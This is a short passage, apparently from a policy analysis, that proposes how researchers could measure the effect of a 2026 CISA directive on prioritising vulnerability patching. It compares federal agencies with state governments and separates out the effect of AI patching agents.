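Researchers could use the directive to collect better evidence. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that CISA must reassess the deadlines and report on how agencies carry them out every year. Researchers could compare how the share of machines patched within three days changes after December 2026 in federal agencies and in state governments, which face many of the same flaws but don't have to follow the directive. They would need to count disconnected systems separately, since an agency can meet a deadline by switching a service off. If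 federal agencies improved more, the directive would probably be the reason. To find out how much AI contributed, researchers would also have to compare agencies that use AI agents for patching with those that don't, and account for the fact that the best-run agencies may adopt them first.
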